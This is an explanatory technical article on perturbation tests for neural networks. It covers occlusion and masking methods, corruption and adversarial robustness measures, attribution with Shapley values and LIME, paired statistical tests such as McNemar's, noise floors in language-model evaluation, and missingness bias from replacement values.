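# Testing neural networks by removing, masking and corrupting their inputs

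## What a perturbation test measures

A perturbation test compares a neural network's output on an input with its output on an altered copy of that input. The tester may delete a word from a sentence, cover a corner of a photograph, add noise to a recording or shuffle one column of a spreadsheet, but does not change the network. Researchers run such tests to find out which parts of an input an output depends on and to measure how well a network performs on damaged input.

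A trained network is a function f that takes an input x and returns scores. An image classifier returns a probability for each class, and a language model returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. A tester can alter the parts of x singly or in groups, and what counts as a part depends on the data. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Transformers for images cut the picture into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Each patch is made up of pixels, and each pixel is a few numbers for colour. In a table, the parts of a row are its values, one per column, such as a patient's age.

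The basic quantity is a subtraction:

f(x) − f(x′)

Here x is the clean input, x′ is the altered copy, and f is the score of one chosen output. If a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.55 after a certain word is deleted, its sensitivity to that deletion is 0.35. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret estimates the importance of an image region this way. With a language model, the output is often a whole response, and the subtraction then uses log-probabilities. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual form, which is the log-probability of the response with the full context minus its log-probability with one passage removed. In natural logarithms, a difference of 2.3 means the passage makes the response about ten times as likely.

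Most methods for finding dependence perform this subtraction and then summarise the results. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods in a single framework. They differ in how they remove a part of the input, which model behaviour they measure, and how they combine the results into a score for each part. The reasoning is older than machine learning, and Covert and colleagues identify it with Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance.

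The standard reference for scoring tolerance to corrupted inputs is Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They proposed reporting a classifier's accuracy on corrupted images alongside its accuracy on clean ones, because classifiers in use often receive poor-quality images.

The same experiment can measure how well a network tolerates damaged input and provide evidence about what its answer depends on, but a good result for tolerance may be a warning about what the network relies on. Suppose a network still answers "dog" after the tester has covered the dog in a photo. The network has tolerated the change, but it may be basing its answer on the lawn in the background.

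### The sliding grey square

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) was an early use of the method on modern image networks. It tested whether a classifier locates the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. The network had eight layers and had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a test image and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They plotted the probabilities by position as a heat map, with low values wherever the square hid something the network needed to identify the correct class.

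One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures shows a pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature in one of the later layers responded to lettering on the car, yet the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. So a part of the picture can strongly activate the network without being the part that most affects its answer, and a test on the output can distinguish the two. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model does localise objects. They illustrated this with three images, which show that it happens but are too few to estimate how often.

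This test takes a lot of computation, because each position of the square needs its own run of the network. The input here was 224 by 224 pixels, so moving the square one pixel at a time would take about 50,000 runs per image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual way to reduce this number, which is to move the square in larger fixed steps. A step of eight pixels reduces it to 784. The amount of computation is still a problem with language models. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to a model are enough to approximate the single-deletion score of every passage in its context.

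### Removing, masking, pruning and corrupting

Removing "great" from "The film was great fun" leaves "The film was fun", a shorter sentence in which the last word has moved up one place. Masking replaces "great" with a neutral mask token, so the other words keep their positions. Token pruning also removes tokens from the sequence, either before the network starts or partway through its layers, so that later layers never process them. Corruption changes the text but keeps part of the original, as in "The film was graet fun".

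Image networks of the kind Zeiler and Fergus tested require a full grid of pixels, so a tester has to replace removed pixels with other values, which are also a signal to the network. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that average or zero values can give the model artificial information, such as grey or black dots. The resulting systematic shift is called missingness bias.

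Masking and deletion can give quite different results even when they hide the same content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that placed irrelevant text between a piece of evidence and a question. The experimenters masked all of the irrelevant tokens in the attention computation, the step in which a transformer combines information across tokens. The two models, from the Llama and Mistral families, could therefore use only the evidence and the question, as in a short prompt, but the masked text still kept the two far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, performance fell by at least 7.9% for both models, and Llama 3 lost 50% on HumanEval, a programming test. Deleting the irrelevant text would have restored the short prompt and its score. A report that says only that the text "was hidden" therefore omits a detail that can change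 the result.

### Single inputs, averages and worst cases

A difference f(x) − f(x′) describes a model's behaviour on one input. Covert and colleagues call such explanations local, and call those that describe behaviour across a whole dataset global. Permutation importance, which shuffles a table column, is a global score. Local and global scores can differ without either being wrong. Deleting "not" from "not good" should raise a review's positive score, and deleting it from "not bad" should lower it. Over a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average change could be zero even though the word matters in every review.

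Tolerance scores have to average over kinds of damage as well as over inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where y is the correct label and c is a corruption, such as fog or blur, drawn as often as it occurs in practice. The formula gives the chance of a right answer on an ordinarily bad image. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, in which an attacker who knows the classifier picks the most harmful small change δ, with a size below some budget b:

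min over δ of P( f(x + δ) = y )

The expression as written uses one δ for the whole dataset. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the other common form, which takes the largest loss for each input and then averages. An invented example shows how much the order matters. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% under fog, 80% under blur and 40% under noise, and all three are equally common. Its average accuracy is 70%. An attacker who must use the same corruption on every image chooses noise, which lowers accuracy to 40%. If the three corruptions fool the classifier on entirely different images, then 10%, 20% and 60% of the images are vulnerable to fog, blur and noise respectively, or 90% in total. An attacker who can choose a corruption for each image therefore lowers accuracy to 10%.

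*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that real classifiers are relatively robust to random noise but vulnerable to worst-case perturbations. A classifier's good score against random noise is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand an attacker. The paper also analyses the cases between these extremes, with bounds that run continuously from one to the other.

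Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a score that needs no correct label. It is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), meaning that the classifier f gives the same answer after a minor change ε to the input x. The score is useful for spotting erratic models, but a high score doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a classifier that gave every picture the same label would score perfectly.

### Altering the input and disabling the network

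All of these tests change the input and leave the network unchanged. Other experiments damage the network itself. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) calls changes to the input external perturbations and changes to the network's learned parameters internal perturbations, and proposes a single sensitivity measure for both. Researchers usually call the removal of whole components ablation. External tests show which parts of the input an answer depends on, while internal tests show which parts of the network produce it.

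Zeiler and Fergus also ran ablations, and one of their results raises a difficulty for both families. They removed layers from an established eight-layer image network and trained each reduced version from scratch. They measured error as the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

| Layers removed | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| Two middle layers | 22.1% |
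| Two late layers | 22.4% |
| All four | 50.1% |

The two removals add 4.0 and 4.3 points separately but 32 together, so adding the separate effects would not have predicted the combined one. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the network's overall depth. Because they retrained every version, the numbers show what a design can do without, rather than what one trained network relied on.

### Redundancy: "great" or "superb"

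The same thing happens with inputs, as a toy classifier shows. Suppose a program labels a review positive (1) if it contains "great" OR "superb", and negative (0) otherwise. A second program requires "great" AND "superb" for a positive label. Both programs classify a review that praises a great cast and a superb script.

| Words left in the review | OR program | AND program |
|---|---|---|
| "great" and "superb" | 1 | 1 |
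| "superb" only | 1 | 0 |
| "great" only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time. Under the OR rule, neither deletion changes the verdict, so both words score 0. A reader of these scores would conclude that the verdict depends on neither word, but deleting both flips it. Under the AND rule, each deletion flips the verdict, so both words score 1. These scores add up to 2, even though deleting both words lowers the output by only 1. Each word also appears to produce the verdict by itself, when it can do so only together with the other.

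Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated the OR case with a person asked for the value of "1 OR 1". The person still answers 1 if either number is hidden, so hiding one number at a time makes both seem irrelevant. They called this approach myopic. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, showed the same failure in a small network with two inputs and called it saturation.

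This problem with redundant inputs also occurs outside toy examples. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used optimisation to construct two image features, either of which was enough on its own to produce a network's output. *TempShap* (2026) measured a milder case in forecasting, where two input columns were equally noisy copies of one signal. Leave-one-out attributed to the pair about half of the performance the model lost when both columns were removed. The pair probably received some credit because a second noisy copy still helps to average out the noise.

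Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to the input, so they include the effect of "great" both with and without "superb". Each word scores 1/2 under both the OR rule and the AND rule, and the two scores add up to 1, which is how much the output drops when both words are deleted.

That corrects the total, but it also gives two opposite programs identical scores. *MinShap* (2026) points out more generally that a feature can contribute a great deal and still be redundant, and that Shapley values do not directly identify redundant features. For the two toy programs, keeping one word and deleting everything else is a check that works and takes less computation. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a language model's output back to texts in a long context, describes this as scoring each text on its own. A single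 word is enough under OR but useless under AND, so the keep-one and delete-one results together distinguish the programs. Such a short list of tests is not enough when there are many parts and groups of three or four back one another up.

If a language model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it barely changes the response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* therefore treats a passage as mostly known to the model already if it has less than an equal share of the total positive score. This rule can go wrong when either of two inputs is enough, as in the OR example. If two passages in the context state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, and the rule would then attribute both to the model's memory even if the model had never seen the fact before.

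## Designing the comparison and measuring the change

A perturbation test should start from a claim that the result could contradict. "The model is sensitive to its input" is true of any useful model. "Deleting the numbers from a medical case lowers accuracy more than deleting the same quantity of other words" could be false, and it already settles much of the design. The rest of the procedure is the same for text, images and tables:

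1. Write down the claim and the smallest change in the output that would matter.
2. Choose the unit of damage (a word, an image patch, a column) and the amount.
3. Fix the random seeds, which are the starting values of the random number generators, so that other testers can reproduce the same damage.
4. Run the clean copy and the altered copy of every item through the same network under the same settings.
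5. Add a random control, which does the same amount of damage to randomly chosen parts.
6. Run the clean items again without altering them. The change in output between the two clean runs is the noise floor.

Step 4 makes the design paired, meaning that each case with numbers deleted is compared with the clean version of the same case. Medical cases differ greatly in difficulty, so if the tester deleted numbers from one set of cases and left a different set clean, a gap in accuracy might only mean that one set was harder.

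### Controls that match the damage

Suppose accuracy falls by 3 points when the tester deletes the numbers from the input texts. A model may do worse on any text with missing words, so the drop supports the claim that the model relies on the numbers only if deleting as many other words at random lowers accuracy less. A single random deletion can happen to remove an important word, so it is better to repeat it several times per case and average the results.

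For an edit that replaces words, a harmless rewording is a more natural control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, so the 14.9% figure on its own is not good evidence of gender bias.

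The control also has to change as much of the input as the edit being tested. In a test on 100 clinical descriptions, Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As that share grew, the rate at which a small Llama model changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. An edit to 3% of the tokens would therefore look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 20%.

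They then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models' treatment decisions. When they compared the effects of these changes with those of paraphrases of matching size, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. All five involved colourful language on the smaller of two models, and none involved gender.

A result like that could also mean the test is too weak to find anything. Yang and colleagues therefore swapped the gender and asked the models "Is this patient male?", which flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. They also tried an edit that should have no effect, raising the patient's age by one year before asking the same question. On the smaller model, four of their five measures found no significant effect, and the fifth only just crossed the 5% threshold. These checks show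 that the procedure can detect a huge effect, but with a sample of 100 it could still miss a real effect of a few points. Paraphrases may also shift the medical meaning slightly, which makes the control stricter than intended.

### Why the clean input has to run twice

Language models usually sample their answers, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they draw less probable tokens. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, two clean runs will differ in correctness on an average of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the questions. A tester who ran only one clean and one altered copy might attribute these differences to the alteration.

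At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which reduces the variation but does not remove it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks under settings that should have given identical results, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates the cause with a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Servers process several users' requests together, and the grouping slightly affects rounding, which can be enough to put "butter" first. The rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

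The noise floor depends on the model and the task, so a published figure can't replace the second run. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, while a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, yet three runs on the same task in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) all had success rates close to 96%.

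Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the sampler's seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Changing the prompt causes a similar problem because it shifts the token probabilities, so the same random number may select a different token.

Averaging several answers to each question is more dependable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

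(V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

Sampling more answers per question reduces only V_answers. In Miller's example V_answers is twice V_questions, so two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

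An effect larger than the variation between repeated runs still needs a control, such as a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues measured the effects of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Fourteen exceeded the variation between runs, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

### Accuracy, flips and McNemar's test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about medical cases, first with the numbers in the text and then without them.

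| | Right without numbers | Wrong without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right with numbers | 770 | 80 |
| Wrong with numbers | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 82%, but 80 answers go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, so correctness changes on 130 questions, or 13%. The 3-point drop in accuracy is only the difference between those two groups.

McNemar's test checks whether the split between them is more uneven than chance would produce. If the deletion were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, the 130 changes would divide into roughly 65 and 65. With b answers going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

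(b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 ≈ 6.9

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 6.9 or more about 0.85% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which here gives 841/130, or about 6.5, and leads to the same conclusion. When few answers change, exact binomial probabilities are safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight answers corrected and one spoiled. The probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction by chance is 20/512, or about 4%.

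A confidence interval is more informative than the test alone, because it gives the range of plausible drops. Score each question 1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.03 and the variance is 0.13 − 0.03², or 0.1291. Miller's paired formula gives

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.1291 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03 ± 0.022

The drop is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 5.2. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate samples, the margin would be about 3.3 points and the interval would include zero. Because the paired interval extends above 5 points, a tester who had decided in advance that a 5-point drop would be serious could not use this result to call the model unaffected.

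The test and the interval concern only the net drop. If 65 answers had gone each way, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though correctness had changed on 13% of the questions. Random variation between runs tends to move equal numbers in each direction, so it inflates the 13% without biasing the 3-point drop. The flip rate in particular should therefore be reported with a noise floor.

Large offsetting changes happen in practice. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found them when they altered networks instead of inputs. They compressed language models by storing the parameters less precisely. Accuracy moved by 2% or less, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. The changes nearly balanced even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in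 probability between the two leading options. Wrong answers had smaller margins on average, so they changed more easily. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

Their flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these changes raised the counts on multiple-choice tests by 20–40%, so flip rates from two studies can be compared only if both use the same definition.

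In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 849 questions about images, applying 19 kinds of image corruption at five severities. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%. Corruption changed whether the answer was correct in 16.9% of the comparisons, and changed the chosen answer in about 24%. Sui and colleagues selected the questions for their sensitivity to corruption, so these rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set.

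### Probabilities and divergence

A flip rate counts a change only when a different option becomes the highest-scoring one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "yes" that falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a real change that the flip rate misses. With two options, an equal fall from 0.52 to 0.42 would flip the answer.

The change in the probability of the original answer captures both cases. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two scores for explanations of text classifiers, measure this kind of change. The measure doesn't show which other answers gained probability. If the probability of pneumonia fell by ten percentage points, the score would be the same whether those points went to bronchitis or to a broken leg.

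A divergence compares the whole distribution over the options. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If option k has probability P(k) on the clean input and Q(k) on the altered one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) )

where the sum runs over all options. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15), or about 0.051. In the opposite direction, from 0.85 to 0.95, it is about 0.070, so a report has to state which distribution comes first. KL is infinite if the altered input gives zero probability to an option that was possible before.

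The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It is the mean of the KL divergences of P and of Q from the average of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1, and here it is about 0.02.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses this divergence to score the stability of whole responses. The tester appends the same reference response to the clean prompt and the altered prompt, then compares the model's next-token distributions at every step of that response. Both prompts share one response because two freely written answers would soon differ, and their later tokens would no longer be comparable. The score is 1 minus the average divergence per step for the most disruptive alteration allowed, averaged over inputs. Maloyan notes that the value depends on how the tester obtained the reference response, so only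 scores from the same protocol are comparable. Maloyan generates it at temperature 0 and describes that setting as deterministic, but Atil and colleagues' results contradict this.

KL values are also hard to compare between datasets. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. A small disturbance moves the margin between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of the disturbance. Quadrupling the KL therefore only about doubles the number of flips, and the factor for converting KL to flips varied fourfold across models and datasets. Total variation is a simpler measure, equal to half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.10 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85. Flip rates followed it closely, with a median ratio of 1.05.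 The study disturbed the networks, not their inputs, so testers who alter prompts should check the ratio on their own data.

Divergences don't show which way an output changed or whether the change was an improvement. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model classify biographies as those of professors or nurses, then swapped the gender in each biography. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also showed a small effect, but not its direction. They found the direction by regressing the change in the model's score on the direction of the swap. Changing a biography to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, but most scores were too far from the decision boundary for this to change the answer.

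All these measures need the model's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Without them, the tester can sample many answers to each version of the prompt and compare the two sets, as *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) does with a statistical test.

### Degradation curves

A result measured at a single amount of damage may depend on the amount chosen. A degradation curve plots accuracy against the amount removed. Suppose accuracy is 90% on clean text, 84% with 10% of the words removed, 70% with 20% removed and 50% with half removed. The mean of the four accuracies is 73.5%, but three of them were measured with 20% or less of the words removed, so the mean mostly reflects accuracy in that range.

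The area under the curve weights each stretch by its width. Joining the points with straight lines gives average heights of 87, 77 and 60 over widths of 10, 10 and 30, and dividing the total area by the full width gives

(10 × 87 + 10 × 77 + 30 × 60) / 50 = 68.8

The random control gives a second curve. If random removal left accuracies of 90, 88, 84 and 72 at the same amounts, the curve's area-based mean would be 81.8. Removing the chosen words would then lower accuracy by 13 points more than removing random ones, on average over the range.

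More than half of the range in this example lies between the last two measurements, where the straight line is a guess. If accuracy fell to 50% by the time a quarter of the words were removed, and stayed there, the area-based mean would be 63.8. If it stayed at 70% until 45% of the words were removed, the mean would be 73.8. Extra measurements are most useful where the curve might bend. Image benchmarks usually report mean corruption error and relative corruption error instead, which scale a model's errors by those of a reference model.

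A smooth curve can also hide erratic behaviour on single items, since a model may get a question wrong at one severity and right again at the next. Sui and colleagues therefore tracked each question across all five severities and separated temporary failures from persistent ones.

### Trying many alterations

*perturber* (2026), a software service for robustness tests, offers 68 ways of altering a text. If a tester tried all of them on a model that none of them affected, about three would still appear significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%.

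The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 68 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0007. Deleting numbers gave a p-value of 0.0085, which would be significant with up to five tests but not with six. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. With 130 changed answers, the numbers of spoiled and corrected answers must differ by at least 23 to be significant in a single test, and by at least 39 in one of 68 tests. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, divides by one fewer test for each successive p-value, and stops at the first failure.

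Deciding on a minimum effect in advance also helps. *Maya a1* (2026), which studied whether the order of the answer options affects a model's choice, required a p-value below 0.01 and a difference of at least 5 points, and made no correction for its ten comparisons. That is reasonable because ten tests at that threshold have at most a 10% chance of producing any false positives, but the same rule would be a poor choice for 68 tests.

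Several altered copies of one question do not count as independent items either. Ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions give 1,000 results, but if a question is unusual, all ten of its results may be unusual too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller reports a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for this grouping and 0.44 without it.

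Averaging over alterations avoids the problem of many tests but can hide a serious failure. If 19 alterations each lower a model's accuracy by 1 point and the twentieth lowers it by 41, the mean drop is 3 points, the same as if all 20 had lowered it by 3. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of altered prompts, therefore reports an average, the largest drop within each group of alterations, and the gap between the best and worst results.

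However, the largest of many measured drops is partly due to chance. Suppose twenty alterations had no effect, and each measured drop had a standard error of about 1.1 points, as in the medical questions example. If the errors were independent, the largest drop would still average about 2 points. The tester should therefore rerun the worst alteration on new items before reporting the size of its drop.

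## Choosing what takes the place of removed input

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter needs a number at every position it covers, so a tester has to replace pixels rather than delete them. If the tester covers a dog with a black rectangle, the change in output, f(x) − f(x′), combines the effect of losing the dog with the effect of adding the rectangle.

Removing part of the input outright is easier with text and with transformers, but the result can still be off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the network was trained on. No replacement avoids every problem, and the best choice depends on the question and the kind of network.

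### Black, grey, blur and noise

Testers often choose black because black pixels have the value zero, which looks neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the choice arbitrary when the tester masks only part of an image or when the network adds constant terms in its layers. Black also cannot remove anything that is already black. Covering the black border of a brain scan with black changes nothing, so the border's measured sensitivity is zero whether or not the network uses it.

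The dataset's mean colour is less extreme, but it still leaves flat patches with sharp edges. Jain and colleagues tried the mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. The results closely resembled those for black.

Blur keeps roughly natural colours and caused less bias in tests by Jain and colleagues, but it leaves some information in the image. They could still roughly recognise the class of a completely blurred photograph. If blurring a region changes the network's output only slightly, the network may need only the region's coarse shape and colour. Blur is therefore a good way to test reliance on fine detail, but a poor way to test reliance on the region as a whole.

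Added noise also leaves some of the content in place. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) warn in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network can rely heavily on a region and still tolerate noise there, so a noise test would make the region look unimportant.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues measured how much damage the replacement itself does. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Both models are small and old by current standards. The researchers removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs in random order, most salient first, or least salient first.

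Image patches were removed by blacking them out for ResNet-50 and by dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. A vision transformer first adds position information to each token, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. The tester can therefore discard some tokens after that step, and the rest keep their original positions.

As more of the image was covered with black squares, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares somewhat resemble. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once 25% of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. ViT-S's predictions stayed the same far longer, and when they changed, it was usually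 to a related class.

This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for ViT-S. The bias was much smaller than ResNet-50's, and dropping tokens instead reduced it further. Part of the improvement therefore came from the transformer, not from dropping tokens.

Dropping tokens works only in whole patches, so removing an irregular object also removes some of its surroundings. The remaining tokens carry their positions, so information about the outline of the gap is still available to the network, although Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask.

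The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a widely used explanation method, hides random combinations of image regions many times and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which regions are visible. The linear model's weights are the importance scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. With dropped tokens the explanations agreed perfectly, but only because there was no colour to vary, so the agreement doesn't show that they were correct.

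In a second, more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction flipped. On ResNet-50, using the model's own explanation flipped predictions about as fast as removing random regions, but on ViT-S, using the model's own explanation clearly flipped them fastest.

### Masking layer by layer

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a way to get closer to literal removal in a convolutional network without retraining it. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network alongside the image. At each convolutional layer it does the following:

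1. It sets the hidden area to zero.
2. It fills a narrow band along the inside of the hidden area's edge with the average of the visible neighbours, working inwards until the band is as wide as the filter.
3. It applies the filter.
4. It updates the mask, counting an output as visible if at least one of the inputs under the filter was visible.

The band prevents the filters from reacting to a sharp edge between the picture and the zeros. Near the end of the network, the method averages the features over the visible positions only.

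Balasubramanian and Feizi tested it on ResNet-50 by removing 16-by-16 patches and averaging accuracy over all amounts of removal, from none of the image to all of it.

| Replacement | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Replacing patches with black or grey squares did more harm when the patches were chosen at random than when the most salient ones were removed first, the reverse of what should happen. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches tend to lie together, whereas random ones are scattered and look like a maze. A tester who used scattered patches as the random control would conclude that the main object matters less than random parts of the picture. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first does more harm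 than random removal, as expected.

The filled band accounts for much of the improvement. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and all three orders, accuracy was 0.560 with the band, 0.450 with zeros in its place, and 0.440 with grey.

The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides. If a tester blacks out a pair of sunglasses exactly, the black shape still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks of their exact shape, then cut each mask into quarters and swapped the quarters between opposite corners. This kept the mask's area and colour but made its outline meaningless. With the exact masks, accuracy was lowest under layer masking, which suggests that black and grey masks had been revealing the class. Accuracy also rose more under layer masking after the swap, and they take this as evidence that layer masking depends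 less on shape. That evidence is weaker, because swapping uncovers parts of the object, and a network that is less disrupted by masks will make better use of those parts.

Colour can mislead in the opposite direction too. Under black masks, the network often classified the prairie grouse as a black grouse.

### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by how far damage shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes. Let p(k) be the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class k, and q(k) the share of damaged inputs. The bias is the KL divergence

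Σ q(k) ln( q(k) / p(k) )

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network assigns half of a set of clean scans to "healthy" and half to "tumour", but assigns 80% of the masked scans to "healthy". The bias is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

A nat is the unit of a divergence computed with natural logarithms. The divergence here takes the damaged frequencies first, and it would be about 0.22 nats in the reverse order.

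Jain and colleagues reported the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when the network predicts all classes equally often. If the predictions on clean inputs are spread evenly over m classes, the KL divergence of the predictions on damaged inputs from those on clean inputs is ln(m) minus the entropy of the predictions on damaged inputs, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

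As with accuracy, opposite changes can cancel out in both measures. Suppose a network labels 50 of 100 clean scans "healthy" and 50 "tumour", and masking flips 30 answers in each direction. The frequencies are still 50/50 and the bias is zero, but 60% of the answers have changed.

A positive value doesn't prove bias either. Suppose half of the scans show a tumour and the mask completely hides half of the tumours. A flawless reader who classified only what was visible would correctly call 75% of the masked scans healthy, which gives a divergence of 0.13 nats. Sridhar and colleagues also tested masks that spared the central patches most likely to contain the tumour, and the predictions still shifted towards "healthy". Masks that avoid the known evidence measure missingness bias better, and the tester should report the flip rate with the result.

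### Retraining on damaged inputs

A network that has seen many masked images during training no longer finds them strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It compares methods that rank pixels by importance:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
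2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every setting because results vary between training runs. They found that several popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

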